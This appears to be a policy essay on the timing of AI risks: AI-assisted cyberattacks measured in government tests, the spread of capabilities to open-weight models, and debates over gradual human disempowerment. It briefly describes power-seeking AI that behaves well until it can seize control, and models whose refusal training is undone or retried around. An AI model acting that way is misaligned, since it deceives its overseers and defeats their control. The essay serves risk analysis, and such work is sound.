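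GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small, had no real users, and lacked some recent security updates. Most importantly, it had automated protection but no security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. Zorz adds that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

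A good security team could make a large difference, but not every organisation has one. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which staff from the US government's cybersecurity agency gained deep access to the networks of two organisations that run critical infrastructure. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Zero Energy lacks defenders, so it is a poor guide to attacks on a well-run bank, but it may be a reasonable guide to attacks on an organisation that doesn't notice intruders.

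Other tests show that these models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any challenges in the highest category, "Elite".

### Catastrophe or serious harm?

So far, the evidence on cyberattacks points to serious harm rather than catastrophe. To kill millions of people, an attacker would probably have to shut down power, water or hospitals across whole countries, and keep them down while engineers worked to restore them. Running the AI might cost relatively little, since a thousand runs like AISI's would come to about $168,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. But the attacker would also have to do three things that AISI's test doesn't cover: obtain a model without safeguards, beat live defenders repeatedly, and then turn access to computers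 into lasting physical damage.

Real-world misuse has also been limited so far. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. AI had made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, with the lower cost partly due to the availability of capable open-weight models. But in *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years, which could cause anything from a local power cut to a national emergency.

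A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so one successful biological attacker could cause a catastrophe, but the public evidence that AI would help such an attacker succeed is much weaker than the evidence for hacking. It consists mainly of a trial with novices and old models, and of companies' judgements about newer models. AI's large improvements in hacking don't establish that it would help with a biological attack, because a person still has to do the laboratory work. I would be surprised if models had improved so much on biology tests without becoming more useful to a trained biologist, but the test scores don't measure how much more useful they have become.

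How much this matters for the crunch-time view depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt expects most failures at this stage to fall short of an existential catastrophe, and even a terrible engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Someone who cares only about existential risk can therefore accept everything above and still think the worst danger comes later. If millions of deaths also count, misuse could matter a good deal. A 1% annual risk over the five years before the window would add up to about 5%, half the 10% assumed for crunch time in the earlier example.

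Defenders of the crunch-time view can also question whether this danger comes before crunch time. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, before crunch time on Cotra's definition but during it on the looser one. Either way, someone who waited for full automation before working on cyber defence would have started after the attacks had begun to rise.

### Whether defenders can keep up

The main reply to worries about misuse is that defenders get the same tools as attackers, sometimes first. Project Glasswing gave software makers access to Mythos Preview while the public had none. Epoch AI reports that one of them, Palo Alto Networks, said the latest models had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks. In a speech on 3 November, the head of the NCSC said that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand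 flaws in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

The curl result is also encouraging. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found little that those tools had missed. Well-maintained software may eventually run short of flaws that AI can find, in which case the risk of cyberattacks would rise for a while and then fall, perhaps before AI research is fully automated. But stronger models might each find new flaws, and the risk would then peak repeatedly.

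After a flaw is found, however, someone has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Suppose that attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a hospital needs 20 days to install the fix, so the hospital is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 19 days. If AI also halves the hospital's time, the hospital is still exposed for nine days, so it is worse off than before even though AI has made both sides faster.

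Defenders also have less freedom to experiment. An attacker loses little when an AI agent breaks something, but a hospital can't let an agent make untested changes to the computers that run its wards. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks are likely to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. In March, security leaders told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. The attacks that the NCSC reported in November fit this account, since they exploited familiar weaknesses that many organisations could have fixed without AI but had not.

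Defence against a biological attack is likely to be slower still. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients while the disease spread. Stronger AI would shorten some of these steps, which is a reason to expect the balance to shift towards defenders later. Until then, an attacker with one capable model might have to succeed only once, while defence would depend on factories, stockpiles and working health services built beforehand.

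## How dangerous capabilities spread after they first appear

Attackers can use a dangerous capability only if they can get a model that has it. At first almost no one can, because only a few laboratories have such a model. The capability then appears in rival companies' products, in open-weight models, and eventually in models that run on cheap hardware. A single technical advance can therefore create a series of risks over months or years.

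| Where the capability exists | Who can use it | What control has gone |
|---|---|---|
| A few laboratories | Staff, chosen partners and anyone who steals the model | Very little, since each developer can still limit access |
| Rival products | Customers of many companies | One company can no longer shut out a user, who can go to a competitor |
| Open-weight models | Anyone who can rent or buy enough computing power | Nobody can monitor all users, ban them or withdraw the model |
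| Cheap hardware | Anyone with a good home computer | Companies that rent out computing power can no longer turn suspicious customers away |

Releasing open weights removes the most control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, improve the safeguards or take the model back. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. When one open-weight model occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again until it complied.

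### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why capabilities tend to spread even if nobody releases model weights. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips did more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation to reach the same result.

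An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) computing operations, where f_h depends on the hardware. The algorithm turns those operations into performance p, so

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. A given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys higher performance, so those who could already afford that level can go beyond it (the performance effect).

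If a large company, a small company and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget, and models become dangerous above a certain level of performance, the large company crosses that level first, then the small company, then the hobbyist. By the time the hobbyist gets there, the large company has moved far ahead and may have found a second, more dangerous capability, which then starts to spread in the same way.

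This simple model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods and uses only AI systems they have trained themselves. In practice, the biggest companies have raised their spending fastest and now keep many of their methods secret. Both extend their lead, while published weights and theft reduce it.

The cost of training a model to a given capability can fall very quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts results from many tests on a single scale and uses it to estimate how fast algorithms are improving. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $2.8 million after two years and about $0.5 million after three.

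The result depends heavily on the rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year, which would leave the cost at $3.7 million after three years. The sixfold calculation leaves out falling hardware prices. If computing power per dollar also improves 1.3 times a year, the cost after three years is about $0.2 million. But the calculation also excludes the cost of skilled staff, data and failed experiments, and assumes the newcomer knows the latest methods.

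The most important omission is that most people never have to train a model. After six months at the sixfold rate, training would still cost about $41 million, far more than most terrorist groups could pay. But if one rich company trains the model and publishes the weights, everyone else can download them for free and pay only to run the model. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for an older closed model that got about as far.

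### How far behind open-weight models are

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. That open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and Raschka compared it with the first publicly available closed model to score as high on an index of general ability. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

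The lag seems to be longer in hacking. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's tests earlier in the year had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the lag has started to grow again.

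The measured lag between open and closed models depends a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 sets of tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Estimates based on public tests may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Measuring from a closed model's public release also leaves out any time its developer had it before then.

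Capabilities take longer to reach cheap hardware, the last stage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Together, these figures suggest that other people can download a model with a given capability three to seven months after the public first sees that capability, and run one at home after about a year.

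The scores in Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) show both effects that Pilz and colleagues describe. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, close to the 165 of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April. But by October the best closed models had reached 171.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time lag between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences.

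Toner responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely, by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and building in safeguards. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but objects that the proposal tries to restrict a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper to achieve. Restricting every model that can help someone engineer smallpox would eventually mean regulating home computers, whereas rules for only the most advanced models can focus on a few enormous computing clusters.

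The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that governments could partly enforce limits on nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium each year. Officials would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

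Toner supports short delays because they lengthen the buffer. Even a company that publishes its weights can delay doing so. Axios' *A chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Better forecasts also help, because people can start preparing before the capability arrives. But the buffer shrinks if developers fail to notice what a model can do, and it may vanish if someone finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking.

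In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) discuss how to use this time. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. People can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. With engineered diseases, for example, companies that make DNA could screen their orders to avoid an attack, health services could stockpile protective equipment to defend against one, and hospitals could keep spare capacity to treat the victims. Society would have to keep assessing new risks and responding to them as AI changed.

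Six months is enough time to fix many software flaws or to rehearse running a hospital without its computers, but not to build a vaccine factory.

The spread of advanced hacking ability is an early test of the buffer. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April, because GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level without causing a disaster. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it.

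Little happened after GLM-5.3's release, which is good evidence against the idea that one such model would immediately cripple society. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if the model had been released in April, because defenders spent the months in between using closed models to find and fix flaws. That extra time may be why the release did little damage.

### New weapons after human-level AI

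New dangerous capabilities could follow the ones spreading today, because AI that speeds up science might keep producing new ways to cause mass harm long after people have learned to control the AI itself.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Luckily, nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set one off with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would eventually have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery, and banning the materials would have meant giving up much of modern life.

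Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what is forbidden, the world can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation is a lower bar than existential catastrophe, and means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

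A period of vulnerability begins when a destructive technology appears and can end when people develop an affordable protection. If no protection is possible, the vulnerability is permanent unless the technology is lost. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis therefore gives no hazard rate, but it describes how a large risk could remain after a safe transition to advanced AI.

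William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a reason to expect new destructive technologies soon after that transition. They argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They think progress on this scale is more likely than not, even though physical experiments and equipment shortages would slow research. It would bring a rapid succession of what they call "grand challenges", meaning developments that force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions.

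The challenges described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* include highly destructive technologies, such as bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons nobody has yet thought of. They also include AI takeover, new ways to concentrate power or lock in values, the rights of digital beings, and the ownership of resources in space. The paper argues that people cannot always leave these problems to later AI systems.

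Faster research could overwhelm the adaptation buffer. In a hypothetical case where one new weapon appears each year, spreads after one year and can be defended against after three, the world is exposed to each weapon for two years, and to an average of two weapons at a time. If research produces ten weapons a year and nothing else changes, the average rises to 20. To bring it back to two, defenders would have to cut each period of exposure from two years to about ten weeks.

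Some weapons would spread much more slowly than that. Anyone could copy the design for a drone swarm, but they would still have to build the drones, and governments can watch factories. The greatest danger comes from weapons that are both easy to copy and cheap to make.

### Whether stronger AI can protect everyone

Each new model could give defenders a head start like the one Project Glasswing gave them. Pilz and colleagues expect the leading companies to continue to have stronger models than most attackers, and suggest using those models for defence. If that advantage lasts, an old capability may be fairly harmless by the time it reaches everyone, and most of the danger may still fall in the short period when frontier models themselves are hard to control.

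However, defence would have to improve a great deal to keep up with the growing number of attackers. Two groups with a 1% chance each of causing a catastrophe in a given year produce a total risk of about 2% a year. If the capability spreads to 40 such groups, defenders would have to cut each group's chance to 0.05% to keep the total at about 2%. Making attacks ten times less likely to succeed would still leave the risk twice as high as before.

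In some fields, even much better AI might not be enough to defend against misuse of weaker models. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an AI that predicts how proteins behave, which might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. A lead also matters less once extra ability stops being useful, as has already happened with reading handwritten digits. Defenders could still run more copies of their models, but whether this protected anyone would depend on whether the technology favoured attack or defence.

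Finding flaws sooner would not remove the delay before fixes reach users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could use that delay to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks.

If some weapon has no technical defence, as in Bostrom's worst case, AI could protect people only by helping governments stop anyone from using it, perhaps by watching everyone all the time. That could greatly reduce the risk from terrorists, but it would give enormous power to whoever controlled the surveillance.

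## How people could lose influence gradually

Unlike misuse, gradual disempowerment could happen even if no person or AI set out to do harm. Companies, governments and ordinary people would only have to keep handing work and decisions to AI because it was better or cheaper.

The main statement of the argument is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, presented a version that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The argument makes six claims:

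1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI will be better at earning those rewards.
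5. Losing influence over one system makes it easier to lose influence over the others.
6. If all three systems drift away from what people want, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the idea that institutions treat people well because they need them. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". A government that starves its population also loses its workers and soldiers. This pressure is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

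The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* disputes even the first claim, objecting that the argument depends on institutions serving people well enough for people to correct them. If institutions already serve people badly, people would lose less protection but would also have less to rely on.

### The economy

People currently produce and buy most goods and services. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. These figures overlap because workers spend their wages. A café can sell coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for wages, and its customers can afford the coffee mainly because they earn wages too.

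Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. AI that could do nearly all intellectual work would leave few such jobs. It could also take over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. People will probably compete with others who use AI before they compete with AI working alone, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues in a study of how AI assistants affect their users. Wages might even rise for a while. In a simplified model in the paper, they grow and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be weak evidence that workers were safe.

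Competition would push companies to replace people with AI. A company that waits for people to approve each decision may lose to a faster rival. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI takes only computing power. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for human staff, but face few comparable costs for AI. If young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

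People could lose economic influence while getting richer. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while people's share of all spending falls from 90% to 10%. They can buy more than twice as much as before, but most of the economy no longer produces things for them. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. Now suppose competition from AI also triples the real price of land, energy and food. People can then afford about three quarters as much of these as they could at the start. If this continued, it would lead to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs in a rich economy, even if entertainment costs almost nothing.

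Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period first. People might live in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling in size, and come under serious pressure only when something basic, such as land or power, runs short.

Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI could help people stage coups, finds the economic argument unconvincing. Even if people stop earning wages, AI systems that own nothing would earn money for their human owners. AI systems that earned wages themselves might still save little, because companies could cheaply make more of them, and competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income and give the money to people. A legal study, *How to Count AIs* (2026), suggests that such a tax might distort behaviour less than taxes on people, since AI may have no leisure to choose over work.

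People could also have AI invest for them, much as they now use fund managers. Davidson expects these arrangements to leave economic power with very few people. That would be bad for most people, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. Davidson answered that this is already true, so he didn't see why relying on investments instead of wages would make people more dependent on the state. Duvenaud responded that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might.

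People may also find it hard to own the assets that grow fastest. The paper cites Beren Millidge's argument that English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. If people's investments grew by 5% a year while total wealth grew by 30%, their share would halve about every three years, even though they were getting richer.

But the landowners lost power to other people, and they didn't have superhuman advisers to tell them which factories to buy. Their history is therefore better evidence that wealth could pass from some people to others than that people could lose it altogether. Duvenaud himself told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep at least a small income forever. But he thinks they would be very vulnerable, because they would nominally own a huge economy that they neither ran nor understood.

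### Culture

The paper uses "culture" to mean beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media, and treats them as competing to spread. Until now, all of these have depended on people. Useful ideas, such as money and ways of settling disputes, helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ideas could also last a long time, but an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

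AI could write stories, recommend them, discuss them and eventually become much of their audience. People have reasons to welcome this, since AI can offer more patience and affection than most people can get from each other, and can make cheap entertainment to suit each person's tastes. As more social life comes to involve AI, people who avoid it will miss out on more. Cultures have had decades to learn about spam and online radicalisation, but they would have much less time to learn about subtler manipulation.

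Ideas might then spread because AI easily reproduces them, whether or not they help people. A small early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, and their writing entered the training data of later models. A few lines of text could then make other companies' models behave similarly.

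In relative disempowerment, human culture might flourish but matter less. The paper compares this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which have used modern tools to make more elaborate art and reach more people while remaining marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people might no longer understand the dominant culture or benefit from it. An ideology that was deadly to its human followers could outlast them because AI would keep spreading it.

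Davidson agrees that culture would lose an important safeguard if it no longer had to keep people productive. But he argues that people with money would still decide which culture succeeded. People harmed by addictive AI content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

Kulveit thinks this gets the relationship partly backwards, because culture shapes what consumers want. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can already influence the political opinions of the very rich. Davidson replies that people will own the AI that produces culture and can therefore control it. Duvenaud points out that people already publish clickbait because it pays, which is a good reason to doubt that ownership will protect the audience. But some people would still be exploiting others, so this too would not be a case of everyone losing influence.

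### The state

States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in armies and obey most laws without being forced. The paper draws on the sociologist and historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order.

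AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace many police officers and soldiers. AI might also draft and interpret laws, which could become too complicated for people to use without AI's help. Governments would have strong reasons to adopt these systems, since rival states would be doing the same and AI officials could be cheaper, faster and more obedient than human ones.

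The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from resources such as oil. These states depend less on taxing their citizens, so citizens tend to be less involved in politics, and rulers can use the resource income to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

The comparison with oil states could understate or overstate the danger. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so an AI-run state could depend even less on its people. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when the state has income besides taxes.

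In relative disempowerment, public services might improve and elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to choose policies and to write and interpret laws. In absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival and treat people as a nuisance or a threat.

Duvenaud adds that governments might have a reason to restrict freedom. If 30% or 40% of adults had no work, they would have far more time to protest, and a state that allowed as much disruption as democracies do today might collapse. People would also be competing for shares of the income the government provided, and if that total were fixed, one group's political success would come at another's expense.

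Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power in this way but doubts that their leaders would. Only a few dozen people might control the leading governments and AI companies, and they could ask honest, superhuman advisers where events were heading. Such a small group would have a good chance of agreeing to prevent its own disempowerment.

Kulveit replies that the person at the top often serves an institution more than they control it. The British government acts in the king's name, for example, but he has little say in what it does. If government AI served the state as an institution, human officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If the AI served a president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist.

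One weakness of the royal example is that kings lost power through violence as well as through gradual changes in how institutions worked. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, which gave later monarchs good reason to give up power peacefully. The history of monarchy fits a violent AI takeover at least as well as a gradual loss of control.

### How losses spread

People normally use their influence over one system to protect themselves from another. Voters can use government to regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain governments. But harmful influence can spread from one system to another in the same way. Tobacco companies used their money to change public policy and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could similarly fund lobbying and advertising to win rules that let them replace even more.

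Attempts to fix one problem can create another. If the state pays everyone an income after they lose their jobs, people can still buy what they need. But the state gains power over them, because they depend on its payments and it no longer needs their taxes. Asking the state to protect people from manipulative AI would give it more control over what they could hear and say. Giving voters more power over the state would help only if AI had not already manipulated their opinions.

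Davidson suggests giving everyone investments and letting them spend only the returns. The government would then not have to decide every year whether to support people. This seems better than an annual payment, although they would still depend on the state to enforce their property rights.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process begins with culture, because people's values affect how they govern both the economy and the state. As evidence that this is already happening, it claims that social media algorithms have changed election results, but it cites only a 2014 work on algorithms. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, also emphasises culture. He worries less about people not getting a basic income than about them coming to believe they should hand as much power as possible to AI as quickly as possible.

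In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, protest and change their minds, so a society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict. Davidson similarly asks why systems that start out serving people wouldn't help keep each other doing so.

The paper answers that competition pushes all three systems in the same direction. That explains how losses could spread, but not why they would spread faster than people could repair them. The outcome would depend partly on whether people noticed the change while they still had enough influence to reverse it.

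### Whether disempowerment requires misaligned AI

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described an earlier version of this danger in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, calling it "going out with a whimper". Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate. It is less useful for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping that voter decide whether the candidate would create the kind of society they want. As AI took over more decisions, society might increasingly pursue measurable substitutes for what people cared about, until human reasoning no longer steered it.

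He also described "going out with a bang", in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until a crisis gives them a chance to take control. Both scenarios assume that alignment fails. In a later discussion, he suggested that a takeover might follow the gradual phase within about a year, in which case that phase could happen entirely within crunch time.

Kulveit and his co-authors make the stronger claim that people could lose control even if each AI did its assigned job. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of their argument depend on either misaligned AI or power becoming concentrated among a few people. He guesses that aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as catastrophe from misalignment or extreme concentration of power. By contrast, Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome even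 if AI is aligned with its developer and user, provided nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "aligned". The paper calls both institutions and AI "aligned" when they satisfy what people want. Even for AI alone, the word can mean several things.

| Whom or what the AI serves | How people could still lose influence |
|---|---|
| A developer or user, on the task at hand | Each AI does its job, but competition between its users leads to a result that none of them wanted |
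| An institution, such as a ministry or company | The institution succeeds while the people nominally in charge approve whatever its AI suggests |
| A particular person, including their long-term interests | That person may keep power, but people with less wealth or worse AI may not |
| Humanity as a whole, according to what people would want after careful thought | People would lose influence only if they would want to give it up after such thought |

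Kulveit is mainly thinking of AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He agrees that disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" meant carrying out humanity's considered wishes. But he and Davidson disagree about more than the definition. Davidson says that even if AI met only Kulveit's lower standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

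Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that before changing how a company or government works, people with wise, aligned AI could ask it whether the change would eventually leave humans powerless, and choose something else if it would. Even leaders who weren't generous or cooperative would have reason to do this, because they would want to protect their own power.

Kulveit questions who would be asking the AI for advice. A government's AI might explain to citizens that they were losing influence but refuse to help them weaken the government. Leaders might also reject the AI's advice, just as many now ignore good human advisers. Greenblatt's argument is stronger for leaders and shareholders who control their own AI than for everyone else.

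Krueger replies with an example of two competing groups. One asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The other asks for the same, but insists that its human members stay in charge. Krueger expects the first group to win and its members to lose control of it.

Greenblatt answers that an aligned AI could gather power just as effectively for the second group and let its members decide later how to use that power. Keeping them alive in the meantime would be cheap, since feeding all of humanity costs about 1% of world output today.

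Greenblatt accepts that caution is a serious disadvantage if alignment is unsolved. In his example, the cautious group is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. It spends one month on safety, which gives it a 50% chance of solving alignment. To win, it must start more than a month ahead, which happens one third of the time. Its chance of both winning and keeping control is therefore one in six, compared with one in two if alignment were already solved.

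Greenblatt treats this as a one-time loss for the group, whereas Krueger expects safety and speed to keep conflicting. A one-time loss of 10% would leave the group with 90% of what it would otherwise have had, but if safety slowed its growth enough to shrink its relative size by 2% every year, it would lose half that size in about 34 years.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, since people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might serve their interests better than they could themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegating decisions, which people do routinely, from permanent disempowerment, which requires that people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

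By that test, a society could let AI run most of its government and remain in control, as long as people could still change the AI's goals or replace it. But a legal right to do so might not be enough, because people would have little leverage to enforce it if the economy and the army could run without their cooperation.

Davidson has also tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, hundreds of companies sell AI that doesn't seek power but spends much of what it produces on worthless goals. People use it anyway because it gives them an advantage over their rivals, and they gradually adopt beliefs that justify the waste. They also prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. Davidson finds this coherent but unlikely, partly because people could use millions of AIs to research how to fix the remaining misalignment.

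Gradual disempowerment could also make other catastrophes more likely. Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. But in the future he considers most likely, people lose only some of their influence gradually before an alignment failure or a faster AI takeover takes away the rest.

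## Whether a gradual loss of influence would be noticed and reversed

The most important claim about gradual disempowerment for the question of timing is that it may have no decisive moment. People would at least know that a coup had happened. If they lost influence through thousands of reasonable decisions, they might never reach a point where they saw the danger and stopped it. But a slow decline could still end in an event that nobody could miss, or people could notice it early and reverse it.

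### Small harms that end in a sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes an irrecoverable collapse.

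In a decisive catastrophe, one AI system does the damage. It reaches nearly every part of society, and each gain in resources helps it gain more. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each do local damage. The effects spread along particular links, such as from job losses to politics, and make each other worse, while society gradually becomes less able to correct itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and internet-connected household devices have given hackers many new ways to break in. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust the news riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts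 grow into wars.

On this account, the risk of collapse rises long before the collapse. Suppose a severe shock hits the world about once a decade. At first, each shock has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible collapse, but accumulating harms double that chance every five years. The risk of collapse is then about 0.2% in the first decade and 3.4% in the third. By the start of the third decade, the world would probably have recovered from a couple of severe shocks, and many people would take that as proof of its resilience.

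However, people can still repair the damage until the trigger comes, so Kasirzadeh's path is easier to reverse than one on which people pass the point of no return without any visible event.

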